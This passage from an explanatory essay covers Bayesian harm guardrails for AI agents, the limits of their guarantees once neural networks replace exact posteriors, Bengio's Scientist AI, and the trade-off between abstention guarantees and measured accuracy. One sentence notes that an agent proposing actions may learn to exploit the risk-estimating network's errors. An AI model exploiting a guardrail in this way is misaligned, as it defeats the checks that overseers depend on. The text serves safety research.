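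With α near zero, the rule based on the main theorem blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little reward. With α near one, the rule rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like a rule that used the average estimate of all the theories. With a uniform prior, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, so the theorem covers only the very cautious end of this range. Averaged over all actions, the estimates overstated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50% chance of harm, the estimates were usually too low when α was large.

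Their paper also has a counterpart to the tank problem. One theory describes what counts as harm, and another describes what the records will show as harm. As long as the recording works, both fit the data equally well, so more data will not favour the correct one. If α is small enough, both remain among the leading theories. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, an agent that follows the most pessimistic theory can avoid the first act of tampering, whereas one that follows only the most probable theory might not.

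### From exact posteriors to neural networks

These proofs require an exact posterior over a class of theories that includes the true one. If the class lacks the true theory, the posterior can concentrate on one that predicts the data well but is wrong about the harm. If the posterior is only approximate, it may give the true theory zero probability. For example, a five-member ensemble assigns a probability of one fifth to each member and zero to every other setting of the network's weights. If all five members have learned to sort by brightness, even the most cautious of them gives no warning.

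A better approximation would not solve the problem of the prior. If a network has a million 32-bit weights and every setting of them is equally probable in advance, each setting has a prior probability of 2 to the power of −32,000,000. Many settings compute the same function, so the true function would have a higher prior probability than that, but nobody knows how much higher. α would have to be smaller than the true function's prior probability, and the leading theories could then include nearly everything the data had not firmly ruled out.

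Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles. A guardrail has to find the most pessimistic credible theory for each action while the agent waits. Some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions no matter how much data is collected. A network that estimates the risk will make its own errors, and an agent proposing actions may learn to exploit them.

Bengio has since proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses this approach as a route to safety by design and describes its long-term plan, which is to train neural networks from scratch to approximate the posterior. One option is the GFlowNet, a method that trains a network to sample candidate theories in proportion to their weight.

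*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the design further. A network estimates the posterior probability of a statement, and a separate layer releases the answer, withholds it or first checks it against a guardrail. The paper argues semi-formally that the predictions are accurate and that the released outputs are safe. Both arguments assume that the network approximates the posterior. The paper also describes a network's quick judgements as potentially incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar inputs, and adds a component that generates explanations for the network to evaluate and average over.

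Researchers can measure how closely a network's beliefs match a true posterior on problems with a known answer. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a language model's probabilities would let someone construct a set of bets that the model is certain to lose, how far its beliefs diverge from an exact Bayesian calculation, and whether the errors lead it to choose worse experiments. Good results would support using such a model, but the harm theorem still would not apply, because it does not allow for approximation error.

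The working demonstrations of the Bayesian query and harm rules therefore use small problems with exact posteriors, one with 531,441 models and the other with 1,024. Held-out thresholds and conformal prediction already work with any trained network because they make no assumptions about its posterior.

### The case for estimates without guarantees

For rich models, a worst-case guarantee may be impossible, and pursuing one can take more questions than the avoided mistakes justify. In the example with conjunctions of 100 variables, a KWIK learner may ask roughly 10¹⁵ questions to avoid at most 101 mistakes. Guessing is better unless one mistake is as bad as asking ten trillion questions.

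GeoQuery offers a more realistic comparison. The best ordinary system that Khani and colleagues cite had a precision and recall of 91.1%, which on 280 questions would mean about 25 wrong answers and no abstentions. Their own system would give no wrong answers but abstain about 115 times. The comparison is rough because the ordinary systems used more hand-designed features. If the only other drawback is having to ask a person when the system abstains, the ordinary system is better as long as one error is less bad than having to ask about 4.6 questions. An error about a state capital may well be less bad than that, but an error on "How many painkillers should I take?", the opening example in Khani and colleagues' paper, is far worse.

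When errors are tolerable, a measured improvement is useful even without proof that it will continue. Franc and Paplham give this view some theoretical support, since abstaining based on expected regret is the best policy on average if the prior is right. A developer who sorts holiday photographs can train an ensemble and measure its selective risk on held-out pictures without needing a guarantee.

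This defence is weaker for an agent that takes many steps because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a 10% chance of harm per action becomes about a 93% chance over 25 actions. It is also weaker when errors are concentrated. The brightness networks may have a low average error rate on a mixed collection of photographs, but someone who meets only US tanks in sun will get only wrong answers, and so will someone whose opponent has discovered the flaw.

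Guarantees have a similar weakness, because each holds only under its assumptions. If the class doesn't contain the true rule, a unanimous learner can be as confidently wrong as the five networks. Data can refute the assumption that it does, called realizability, by showing that no rule in the class fits, but can never confirm it. Users of held-out bounds can at least compare new inputs with earlier ones, although this won't reveal whether the correct labels have changed.

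Khani and colleagues suggest combining a unanimous system with an ordinary one. The unanimous system would certify answers to the 59% of questions on which all its models agree. The ordinary system would answer the rest, or a person would if an error could be dangerous.
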